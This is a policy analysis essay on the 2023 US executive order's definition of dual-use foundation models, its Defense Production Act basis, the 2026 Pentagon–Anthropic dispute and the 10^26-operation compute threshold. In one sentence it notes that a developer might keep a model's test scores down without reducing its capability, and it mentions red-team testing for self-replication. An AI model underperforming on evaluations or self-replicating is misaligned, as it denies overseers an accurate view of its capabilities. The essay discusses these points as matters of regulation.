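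If the company had instead removed virology from the training data, the model would never have learned how to grow the pathogen. The safeguards sentence would not apply, since there would be no unsafe capability to block. The model would be outside the category unless it was dangerous in some other way or somebody could easily teach it the missing material. The order sets no limit on the money, time or skill that "easily" allows, and it does not specify whose effort counts. Retraining that takes the company's engineers an afternoon may be impossible for a customer without access to the weights. If the weights are open, anyone with the skill can try. Connecting a model to hacking tools could also make it far more dangerous without changing its weights, and it is unclear whether that counts as modifying the model.

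The definition ignored safeguards, so a careful company's model got the same label as a careless one's. Section 4.2 asked companies to report on their safety measures, and if good safeguards had taken a model out of the category, officials would have received no reports on the models whose safety depended most on them. Giving both companies the same label may seem unfair to the careful one, but this is tolerable when the label brings only a duty to report. It would be much harder to defend if the label brought a ban or a license requirement.

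### Vague words and a fixed floor

A company can count its model's parameters, but the definition also refers to "high levels of performance", which Bullock and colleagues point out cannot be determined objectively in the way the size of a dataset can. They warn that when it is unclear what a rule covers, some companies will do more than the law requires and others will break it unintentionally.

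The usual reply is that section 3(k) was never meant to define the class by itself. Bullock and colleagues call it "quasi-statutory" because it gave the general idea and the order told Commerce to supply measurable technical conditions. Congress often leaves such details to agencies, even for much simpler products. For example, an energy law regulates "small electric motors" without stating precisely how small. The Department of Energy decided in 2010 that the term covered motors of between a quarter of a horsepower and three horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that anything over one horsepower was too powerful to be small. In 2011 a court upheld the department's figures under a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court has since abandoned.

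Precise numerical limits can also fail, and they can go out of date faster than vague descriptions of danger. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. Ordinary computers kept reaching the limit, so the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and Bullock and colleagues write that the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years.

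BIS's proposed rule in the Federal Register repeated the definition in section 3(k) almost unchanged but based the duty to notify on the amount of computation. A company could therefore tell whether it had to contact BIS without deciding whether its model's performance was "high", and BIS could leave that hardest part of the definition unexplained.

The minimum of tens of billions of parameters is fairly clear, but it may exclude the wrong models. NIST acknowledged in a footnote that people can also misuse many smaller, specialized models. Tim Fist of CNAS noted that researchers had shown how to take an AI system for finding medicines and "run it in reverse" to look for harmful substances. Such a system would be too narrow as well as too small to meet the definition. Developers can also "distill" a large model by training a smaller one to imitate it. In the handbook by Adams and colleagues,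 Miranda Bogen raises this problem for a later California law with a compute threshold, but it applies equally to a parameter count.

The parameter floor spares students and small firms, and parameter counts do rise with capability to some extent. Bullock and colleagues consider training compute the better proxy but see some use in parameter count as a partly redundant backup. Section 3(k), however, makes size a requirement rather than just a piece of evidence, so a model with 8 billion parameters is excluded even if every expert agrees that it is dangerous. Commerce could update the technical conditions for reporting, but only the president could amend the definition. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, has since argued that definitions of frontier models should change as capabilities and efficiency improve, which a fixed floor in a presidential order does not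 allow.

California's 2025 law defines a foundation model more simply. Bogen explains that its definition keeps the broad data and the adaptability but omits self-supervision, the parameter floor and the dangerous tasks, and that the law then uses a compute threshold to identify "frontier" models. Some vagueness remains, and she expects disputes over what counts as a "broad data set".

### "Dual-use" with little about the military

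A reader could easily assume that "dual-use" in the order's label has the same meaning as the older export-control term. For example, JD Supra's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*, a legal briefing, mentions "dual use goods" in the export-control sense and the order's "dual-use foundation models" in the next sentence.

Singh describes another tradition behind the word. Biologists use "dual-use research of concern" for work that is meant to do good but could also help someone do harm, such as a study of how a virus spreads. The term applies even when no military is involved. The order's meaning is closer to this one, but it covers only a few of the possible harms and, as Singh notes, leaves out surveillance, repression and discrimination. Civil rights and labor groups objected that the order had based its most concrete category of model on national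 security alone.

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, object that the category misses most existing military uses. They accept that AI models are dual-use in the old sense, but argue that policymakers concentrated on hypothetical CBRN weapons and neglected intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (finding and tracking people and things to attack). They point to Lavender and two other AI systems that Israel used in Gaza, which relied on personal data and, they argue, facilitated many civilian deaths. They also cite a proposal to use images from OpenAI's DALL-E to help Pentagon computers recognize battlefield conditions, and a contractor's offer to generate targeting reports automatically from public sources.

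They argue that the dangerous material is often the personal information in a commercial model's training data, which an adversary could extract or use to identify targets. Keeping the weights secret would not prevent this, because some attacks need only the model's answers. They also argue that narrow models built for a particular military purpose can do better at their task than general ones, and that rules written for large foundation models don't cover these narrow models. They want policymakers to consider removing personal data from training sets and separating military models from commercial ones.

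The open list in section 3(k) partly answers the complaint by Khlaaf and colleagues. If a hostile state could use an American model to find and target American soldiers, that would be a serious security risk, and the definition could cover it. The proposed reporting rule also discusses military equipment at some length, including aircraft, tanks, missile launchers and devices for intercepting signals. But BIS wanted to make sure that American defense manufacturers could use the new models safely and did not fall behind foreign competitors. The proposed rule treats military use mostly as a benefit to secure, which tends to support the complaint.

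Their evidence is weaker on foundation models than on military AI in general. They acknowledge that Lavender and the two other systems are not foundation models, and several of their examples of commercial foundation models are sales pitches or proposals. Much of their paper is also about harm that armies using AI might do to civilians, whereas the order dealt with harm that a model might do to the United States. A definition written for the order's purpose was unlikely to serve theirs, though a less ambitious label than "dual-use" would have made that clearer.

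### Sorting a general-purpose technology

Some critics doubt that anyone can sort general-purpose models by danger. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, responded to the first draft of NIST's guidelines in *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). It asked the government to distinguish predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those of chatbots. The same chatbot may be harmful in one setting but not in another.

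NIST conceded much of this, writing that misuse risks "are not a function of the model alone". Someone planning a chemical attack has to obtain materials, make the weapon and deliver it, and the model may help with only one of those steps. Existing controls on the materials may matter more than the model's capabilities.

The closing chapter of the handbook by Adams and colleagues suggests that lawmakers can sometimes avoid the problem by writing rules about the harm instead of defining AI. Its example is early American telecommunications law, which was written for voice calls over dedicated circuits. Officials later struggled to fit data networks into it.

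The order's reports were meant to give early warning, which rules about harm would not have done. A model could help thousands of chemists with legitimate work and still fall under section 3(k) if it was also very good at one seriously dangerous task, so the definition did not require anyone to sort models into good and bad. If nobody can foresee all the uses of a general model, that is a reason to ask its developer for the test results.

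The danger requirement may exclude fewer models over time. Finding flaws in software is part of being good at programming, so as general models improve at ordinary work, more of them will also become capable of serious cyberattacks. Eventually nearly every large model could qualify, and "dual-use" would add little to "foundation model". NTIA and NIST already used "foundation model" in their documents as shorthand for "dual-use foundation model". According to the Congressional Research Service, Executive Order 14409 still treats advanced AI systems as potential dual-use tools. But it selects them with a test of cyber capability, so the government can raise the threshold as ordinary models improve.

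## Finding the legal power in the Defense Production Act

Biden relied on section 705, in Title VII of the Defense Production Act (DPA), for the power to make private developers answer questions about their models. The wording of section 705 suits the order's reporting requirements fairly well, but the rest of the act is about producing goods such as steel, vaccines and missiles, and suits them less well. Most of the legal dispute came from that difference.

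### The three titles still in force

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, in the first months of the Korean War. The original act had seven titles. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let four of them expire in 1953. Those four had allowed the president to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labor disputes and control consumer and real estate loans. The requisition power was still in force when Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, but his lawyers admitted that he had not met its conditions. Titles I, III and VII remain in force.

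Title I lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before other orders. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, recounts in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the government used Title I during the Korean War to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to national defense. In 2020 Trump used Title I to have General Motors and other companies make ventilators, and in 2022 Biden used it to give infant formula makers priority for ingredients.

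Title III lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to companies that expand production of what the country needs for defense. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) gives examples of its use from munitions to clean energy, and describes a newer one from July 2025, when the rare-earth mining company MP Materials announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock.

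Title VII contains the act's definitions and various other powers, including one that lets competing companies plan together for a crisis without breaking antitrust law. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can require reports, inspect a company's books and premises, and take sworn testimony from "any person", as far as he thinks necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the act. Congress also specified that this power "includes the authority to obtain information in order to perform industry studies" of how well American industry can support national defense. That clause was the most useful for the order, because such a study could cover a great many facts about an important industry.

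### From Congress to the Bureau of Industry and Security

The power passed through several hands before it reached an AI company:

1. Congress gave it to the president in section 705.
2. In 2012 President Barack Obama delegated it to the Secretary of Commerce, among others, in Executive Order 13603, which distributes the DPA's powers across the government.
3. The Commerce Department delegated it again to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which uses it to survey industries that supply the military.
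4. In October 2023 Biden's order told Commerce to use it on developers of dual-use foundation models and owners of very large computing clusters.
5. BIS sent its mandatory survey in January 2024, and that September proposed to add quarterly reports to its existing regulations on industrial surveys.

Biden therefore instructed Commerce to act but gave it hardly any new power. When Trump revoked the order, he removed that instruction, the fourth step, and left the other steps in place. A later Secretary of Commerce could send the same companies another survey without a new executive order, as long as section 705 is in force.

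The idea of using the DPA for AI also predated the order. In April 2021, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *A DPA for the 21st Century* by James Baker, a former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. Baker argued that an updated act could help the government encourage the development and governance of AI, and that debating its use would expose gaps in the law. Matheny and Buchanan had both worked at CSET, so they could easily have known of the proposal.

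### Commerce's argument

BIS had to connect reports about AI models to "national defense". The DPA defines that term as military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, some kinds of foreign assistance, and "any directly related activity". BIS explains its reasoning in the proposed reporting rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024).

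Makers of military vehicles, radar and cybersecurity software already use AI, and BIS expected them to need dual-use foundation models to keep up with foreign competitors. The DPA states that the competitiveness of American industry affects its ability to support national defense. BIS therefore argued that the government should know how many companies are building these models, plan to build them or own the necessary hardware, to decide whether it needs to stimulate more development.

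Knowing who the suppliers are is of little use if their models fail. BIS wanted to know how developers trained their models to respond to different inputs and how they had tested them, because a model that behaves unpredictably inside a weapon could injure or kill people. It asked about cybersecurity because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model that the military had come to rely on.

BIS then considered how enemies and terrorists could use the models. It wanted the results of red-team tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. With those results, the government could decide whether to invest in the defense industry to counter the dangers.

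Most of this would make sense in a survey of companies that forge titanium. The government expects to need a product, so it asks who makes it, whether it breaks, and whether a saboteur could get at it. The red-team results are different because they address the government's worry about what other people could do with the product. That worry was much closer to the White House's reason for wanting the reports, but it has the weakest connection to production. BIS made the connection by treating dangerous capabilities as a reason the government might invest in defense, which is logical but a little indirect.

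The act offered a more direct legal basis, though BIS made surprisingly little use of it. BIS quoted only the first sentence of the statutory definition of national defense. The next sentence adds emergency preparedness and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". A model that can find security holes in the software running a power grid is clearly relevant to protecting the grid. The DPA's definition of critical infrastructure also closely resembles the 2001 wording that section 3(k) borrowed. The order's drafters seem to have seen this connection, since section 4.2 mentions protecting critical infrastructure as one of its purposes.

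### Purpose against text

No court ruled on these arguments before Trump revoked the order. The fullest legal criticism is in Mehra's Mercatus Center brief. She concedes that Biden "plausibly derived" the disclosure requirements from section 705, and that the section's broad wording would give a president significant discretion. But she notes that this discretion extends only to enforcing or administering the DPA, and she takes the act's main purpose to be keeping critical goods and services available. AI was not in short supply, and by her figures the market produced more than $214 billion in revenue in the year after the order.

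French Hill, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, took a similar view in 2026, saying the act "should be trying to manage scarcity".

The text better supports Commerce's position. Some uses of Title I require scarcity, but section 705 does not mention it. The clause on industry studies covers industry's capabilities, and an official who could ask only about goods already in short supply would learn about every shortage too late.

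Mehra is more persuasive about motives. She quotes passages of the order on labeling AI-generated content, discrimination, and workers whom AI might displace, and correctly argues that these concerns are too far from national defense to justify a demand under the DPA. But the passages come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle, which apply to the whole document, while section 4.2 requires information about training, weights, security and tests. A judge might still take a president's stated purposes into account, and Biden would have had an easier case if he had put the DPA provisions in a separate order about defense.

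The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, made the complaint more bluntly. Its paper *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing Should Prompt Congressional Reevaluation* finds hardly any provable link between AI and national defense. It quotes section 4.2 on the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI" but stops shortly before the words "including for the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure". It also cites a $5 million prize, then unclaimed, for an AI model that could match a gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and calls it "a far road" from there to designing weapons of mass destruction. AFP reported in July 2026 that AI systems from two Chinese companies had scored 100% on that year's Olympiad. Skill at mathematics does not prove skill at making weapons, but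 the paper's argument relied on the models' limitations, and the models soon became more capable.

Mehra proposes that future orders under the DPA should address a specific threat, meet a tangible defense need, and have a clear "nexus" with the law's purposes. The nexus requirement comes from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court applied it to an order that President Bill Clinton had based on a broadly worded procurement law. Mehra says courts would probably defer to an order from Trump requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities in order to guard against foreign adversaries. She also thinks an order could lawfully require developers to train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, which is considerably more intrusive than requiring a report. So she objects mainly to Biden's reasons, and her analysis would still allow a president to use the DPA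 to make AI companies disclose information. The argument BIS had published four months earlier supplies much of the connection to defense that she found missing.

### A survey or a standing rule

The January 2024 survey resembled the studies BIS had long done of other industries, in which it sent companies questions and studied their answers. The September proposal would have required the largest developers to report every quarter for as long as they met the criteria. Mehra thought the information was better suited to preparing future regulation than to producing anything for defense. The open-ended reporting requirement makes that view more reasonable, since a study normally ends.

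BIS anticipated the objection that an industry study should have an end date by describing the reports as "an ongoing assessment of the AI industry". The statute also supports repeated reporting, because it allows the president to act "by regulation" and to require reports as well as answers to a single questionnaire. The government also has a decent reason to ask more than once, because last year's best AI model is already out of date. The quarterly rule was still more open to legal challenge than the survey. BIS could defend the survey as a familiar practice applied to a new subject, but to defend the rule it would have had to show why an industry study should continue indefinitely.

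### How far "national defense" extends

In 1950 the DPA's definition of national defense covered military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, and critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Levin (2025), in testimony to Congress for the Congressional Research Service, points out that each addition also broadened the purposes for which a president may use the act.

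Critics therefore have a point about how broadly the act is now used, though Congress did much of the broadening. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the act as a general-purpose tool that administrations of both parties have used under an ever-expanding idea of defense. Mehra's list of improper uses includes both Trump's order to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic and Biden's help for infant formula. Phil Gramm, a Republican who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, once called the DPA "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law" when objecting to Clinton's use of it on natural gas suppliers during California's energy crisis.

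Mehra argues that the definition covers only tangible things and threats that are immediate or foreseeable, and that the dangers of AI were speculative. But the definition includes stockpiling and emergency preparedness, and people stockpile masks before a pandemic starts. If the government may buy equipment against a biological attack that might never happen, it is hard to see why it could not ask whether a new technology makes such an attack more likely.

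### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, courts hesitate to read vague statutory language as granting a power of vast economic or political significance, because they assume Congress would have granted such a power clearly. The Supreme Court set out the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022 and, as Rozenshtein notes, more recently used it against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

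Mehra thinks a court could have applied the major questions doctrine to the order. She has no figure for the cost of the reports, but expects that companies would need specialized staff and might delay product releases. As evidence of political significance, she cites the 694 AI bills that legislators introduced in 45 states in 2024. But she acknowledges that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to agency regulations, not executive orders, and that they defer more to a president on national security and foreign affairs.

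The larger difficulty with applying the major questions doctrine is that section 4.2 required very little. Regulating AI is certainly a major question, but sending questions to a few very rich companies, under a statute that expressly permits the president to demand reports, probably is not. The doctrine would have mattered much more if Commerce had tried to use the reports to control the models.

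Republicans who called the order "overreach", as Rozenshtein recalls, were often objecting to more than the reports. One House member complained that Congress had never authorized the administration to treat AI differently from other technologies. That fairly describes the political situation in 2023, but it doesn't settle the legal question, because the statute covers "any person" and has no exception for software. The National Taxpayers Union offers a more practical version of the complaint. Its proposals would require Congress to approve new interpretations of the act promptly and would put an expiry date on uses outside a narrow core of defense.

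### What section 705 could not do

A licensing regime needs an official who can refuse permission, and section 705 gives no official that power, although the National Taxpayers Union called the order a "backdoor licensing regime". If a developer reported that its new model gave a beginner excellent instructions for growing a pathogen, BIS could ask follow-up questions, demand records, inspect the premises and question the company's scientists under oath. It could not use this section to make the company delay the release, add a safeguard or cancel the model. A power to obtain information also does not clearly include a power to make a company run new tests, and BIS proposed to collect the results of tests that companies had already conducted.

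The maximum fine for refusing to answer is $10,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of a large training run. The low fine matters less than it seems to, because the act also makes willful refusal a crime and a company hoping for federal contracts has other reasons to cooperate.

Even without the power to stop a dangerous model, officials who learned of one could have warned other agencies, tried to persuade the developer to wait, or gone to Congress with evidence. Critics who feared that reporting would lead to regulation were right that it could make regulation easier to write, but regulation would have required another decision by someone with the authority to make it.

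### The threat to use Title I against Anthropic

The DPA's stronger powers entered the argument in 2026, in a dispute over military use of AI rather than over reports. The Pentagon had agreed to a contract with Anthropic that prohibited the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that officials threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to invoke the DPA to use its software anyway.

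Rozenshtein concluded that Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, which he called an "enormous escalation" from Biden's use of Title VII. The strength of the government's case would have depended on what it demanded. Title I clearly lets the government go ahead of other customers for a product that a company already sells. Its powers to force a company to accept a contract and to allocate services go further, and presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War. Baker, who wrote the CSET report, compared its sweeping language to the kind that executive branch lawyers slip into a bill "when no one is watching".

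The Pentagon might have demanded Claude without the restrictions in the contract. The government could argue that it wanted the same model weights on different terms, and that Title I lets a president allocate services on whatever conditions he considers necessary. Anthropic could argue that the restrictions were part of the service and that no customer got Claude without them, so the government was demanding a product that did not exist. Under Commerce's regulations, a company can normally reject a priority order for something it does not supply, although Commerce can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thought the question was close, but that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government.

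Making Anthropic retrain Claude to remove safeguards from the model itself would have been harder to justify, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The nearest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One magistrate judge refused to order Apple to help because Congress had not granted that power. The government would have had a firmer basis under the DPA than it had against Apple, since the DPA expressly allows some compulsion and its definition of services includes developing critical technology. But it would also have faced the unsettled free-speech argument that a company's choices in training a model are a form of expression.

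Rozenshtein says Biden's order "cuts both ways" for Anthropic. The order had treated AI models as covered by the DPA, and the companies had answered the survey, so Anthropic would have had trouble arguing that the act did not apply to AI at all. But the power to ask about a product does not include the power to take or redesign it, so Anthropic could have accepted the 2023 precedent in full and still disputed the Pentagon's demand.

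BIS's reasoning from 2024 could likewise help either the government or a developer. To justify a reporting rule, BIS had written that the government must be ready to ensure that American companies' models "are available to the defense industrial base", which is very nearly the premise that an order under Title I would need. It had also warned that unreliable models are hard to use where accidents could kill people, which supports a developer's reluctance to see its model in an autonomous weapon. The officials who drafted the proposal presumably had neither use in mind. They included a defense rationale because the statute required one, but a later administration could use it for other purposes.

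According to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026), the Pentagon raised the DPA in the negotiations but never invoked it, so the law was not tested. Anthropic kept its restrictions, and Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out its products over six months. Rozenshtein observed that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to the supply chain and the other treated its technology as essential to national defense. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, in their *Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, objected that Congress had passed the act to mobilize the country's resources in emergencies, which is close to what Republicans had told Biden.

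### Renewal in 2026

The DPA expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950. Recent renewals have been short. The act lapsed in October 2025, and a law passed that November revived it until January 30, 2026. The annual defense law then extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*.

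Congress then extended the DPA by only ten weeks, from September 30 to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The extension was one line in a stopgap spending bill. According to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026), the bill passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48 and became law on September 2. As of December 5, 2026, the DPA was in force with six days left.

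Section 705 is not among the few provisions exempt from the expiry date, so the power to demand information would lapse with most of the act. *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a note from the law firm Haynes Boone, explains that agencies can generally keep carrying out contracts they had given priority before a lapse. They cannot award new priority contracts during one. Congress now renews the act for a few months at a time, which would have made it an awkward basis for a standing duty to report every quarter.

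The main proposal for a longer renewal is the DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, which would extend the Defense Production Act to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. In June, Hill also filed the *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which would have put a plain extension to 2031 into the annual defense bill.

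H.R. 7688 would limit the use of Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That might have complicated Hegseth's threat, but only slightly, because a president can declare a national emergency himself. The bill would keep the power to demand information but bar the president from using that power to collect sensitive personal information. It would also raise the maximum fine for refusing a demand from $10,000 to $100,000. Finally, it would add public health emergency preparedness to the definition of national defense, which would make it easier to justify asking whether a model can help someone create a pathogen.

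The bill does little about AI. It would create a subcommittee on emerging technology within the committee that coordinates use of the DPA, and AI is one of six fields the subcommittee would consider when choosing technologies to study. The Congressional Research Service describes nothing in the bill that would restore or forbid the reports, or settle whether Title I can force a developer to change a model.

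Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, responded to the Anthropic dispute by proposing an amendment to prohibit agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to let the government use high-risk technology in ways that could harm Americans. Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026) reported that the committee rejected it 16–25 in March. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, thought the amendment was out of place in a bill that normally had support from both parties. "We haven't even figured out what to do on artificial intelligence as a body," he said.

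## Setting the threshold at 10^26 operations

Companies had to report on models they were still planning, so Commerce needed a test they could apply to a plan. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to write one in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update it regularly. However, TIME's *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (2023) reported that Paul Scharre of CNAS thought experts did not yet know how to identify a sufficiently dangerous model. The order's interim thresholds applied until Commerce wrote its test, and BIS kept the same numbers in its 2024 proposal.

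### Why count operations

A company knows roughly how much compute a model will take before it starts training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that large runs cost millions of dollars, so developers plan them carefully and can estimate the total from the model's design and the amount of data. A cloud provider can check the figure against its own records of chip use, without seeing the model or the data. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also avoids covering students and small firms.

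The alternatives are harder to use this early. Nobody can count a model's users before its release. Test scores for a model's abilities are available only after training, and a developer might be able to keep a score down without making the model much less capable.

Compute is a less reliable guide to danger. The scaling laws connect compute to a model's errors at predicting its data, but fewer errors don't always mean more ability, and more ability doesn't always mean more harm. Some abilities appear suddenly, and on a few tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones. The harm also depends on how many people want to cause it and how well society can cope. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and would use it only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look. They compare this to the Environmental Protection Agency's approach of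 first checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then doing a thorough risk assessment. Section 4.2 fits that role fairly well, because crossing the threshold led only to reports.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told TIME that companies might try to get similar performance while staying under the threshold, particularly if they feared exposing trade secrets. Heim and Koessler reply that a developer who uses the same methods with less compute ends up with a weaker model. Their argument is good when a developer would have to cut compute by half, but a developer planning 1.01 × 10^26 operations could cut 2 percent and hardly notice the difference.

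### Estimating a training run

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter for each token. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more.

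Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, or about one sixteenth of the order's threshold. To reach 10^26, the developer would need about 1.1 trillion parameters with the same data, or about 240 trillion tokens with the same number of parameters.

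The formula leaves out some minor operations. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, N is the number used, since unused parameters require no operations. The compute threshold therefore mostly avoids the counting problem in section 3(k)'s minimum size. Training compute grows about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler, so a developer whose estimate is off by a tenth will usually still know which side of the threshold a model is on.

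### From operations to chips and dollars

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, converted the thresholds into dollar costs in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024). He assumed that a developer rented Nvidia H100 chips for $2 an hour each. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations per second when it stores numbers in a compact 8-bit format. Clark assumed 40 percent of that speed, or 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour per chip, because real training runs lose time moving data and waiting for other chips. The last row below applies his assumptions to the order's biological threshold.

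| Operations | H100 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | With Clark's allowance for bugs and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 34.7 million | $69 million | $104 million |
| 10^25 | 3.47 million | $6.9 million | $10.4 million |
| 10^23 | 34,700 | $69,000 | $104,000 |

Clark estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $119 million on Nvidia's older A100 chips, before any allowance for failures. Clark's figures cover only computing, not salaries or the experiments that precede a big run.

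By Clark's figures for the H100, a cluster would need about 50,000 chips to reach the order's other threshold, a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. Renting the chips would cost about $2.4 million a day. Buying them at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $1.5 billion, not including the building and electricity. At 40 percent of its peak, the cluster would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations (compared with 11.6 days at full speed), and renting it for those 29 days would cost about $70 million.

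A company could also have to report a model but not the cluster that trained it. For example, a cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak would be too small to report, but it would reach 10^26 operations in about 145 days. For foreign customers of American cloud companies, the order combined the two tests, so a training run counted only if it exceeded 10^26 operations and used a cluster above the reporting threshold.

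People often confused the model threshold with the threshold for computing clusters. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* described the model threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", a speed that would require a million clusters of the reportable size.

### The counting rules of 2024

The order did not define how to count an operation. BIS partly addressed this in a rule it proposed in the Federal Register in September 2024. Chips spend most of a training run multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. BIS would count that step as two operations, in line with industry practice and the formula above. A company that counted it as one could have trained a model twice as large before having to report it.

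BIS also specified that a cluster's peak speed should be its speed "without sparsity". Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, and if half of a model's weights are zeros arranged in the right pattern, the chip runs twice as fast. Nvidia advertises this doubled speed, 3,958 trillion operations per second, in its H100 data sheet, but Clark halves it because developers can rarely use the feature in training. Under the advertised figure, a cluster of about 25,000 H100s would have been reportable, and BIS's rule raises that number to about 50,000.

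Neither the order nor the proposal specified which number format to use when calculating a cluster's peak speed. The H100 is half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so a company with 70,000 H100s would have been above the threshold using the 8-bit figure and below it using the 16-bit one. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a paper from the AI company Cohere, lists uncertainty over how to calculate operations among its objections to the approach.

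BIS also proposed changing the definition of a cluster. Under the order, the machines had to be in a single datacenter and connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. The proposal dropped the single-datacenter requirement and raised the network speed to more than 300 gigabits per second. This would stop companies from avoiding reporting by splitting their chips between two buildings joined by a fast link, but it would also exempt large clusters with slower networks.

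It was less clear how the threshold applied to later training. BIS defined "training" to include fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. But its threshold applied to a "training run", while the order's applied to the compute used to train a model. If one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another trains it for 2 × 10^25 more, the finished model has taken 1.1 × 10^26, but neither company has done a run above the threshold. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), the paper by Anderljung and colleagues that made the fullest public case for governing models, had warned of this problem.

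Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run toward the threshold. They found that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as the main run, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of among language models. Many companies may also fine-tune the same model, and requiring each of them to recount the compute would be inconvenient.

### Where 10^26 came from

The order gives no reason for choosing 10^26, but the number was already in circulation.

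*Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), testimony that RAND's chief executive gave to a Senate subcommittee in April 2023, urged the use of the Defense Production Act to make companies report large clusters, training runs and models. It suggested more than 1,000 chips, 10^27 "bit operations" and 100 billion parameters as examples. Matheny did not define a bit operation, but American controls on chip exports multiplied a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it used. If he meant the same thing, his figure equals about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations with 16-bit numbers or 1.25 × 10^26 with 8-bit ones, both of which are close to the order's threshold.

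The exact figure appeared that July in *Frontier AI Regulation*, as an example of a simple cutoff. The paper also warned that better algorithms would get more ability out of the same compute over time, and that any definition would probably include some harmless models. On September 19, RAND's Jeff Alstott gave a Senate subcommittee the same number in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), describing it as "several times larger than any AI system made before". RAND reportedly helped draft section 4, so Alstott is an obvious route by which the number could have reached the order. But he did not invent it, and the White House could have found it in the July paper.

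Alstott wanted much stricter requirements for developers above the threshold. They would have had to maintain proper security and undergo an independent assessment, which he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, and models that failed could be held back. The order used the same threshold but required only reports, so it is hard to accept the claim in Senator Cruz's letter from the Senate Commerce Committee that the order captured all of Alstott's recommendations.

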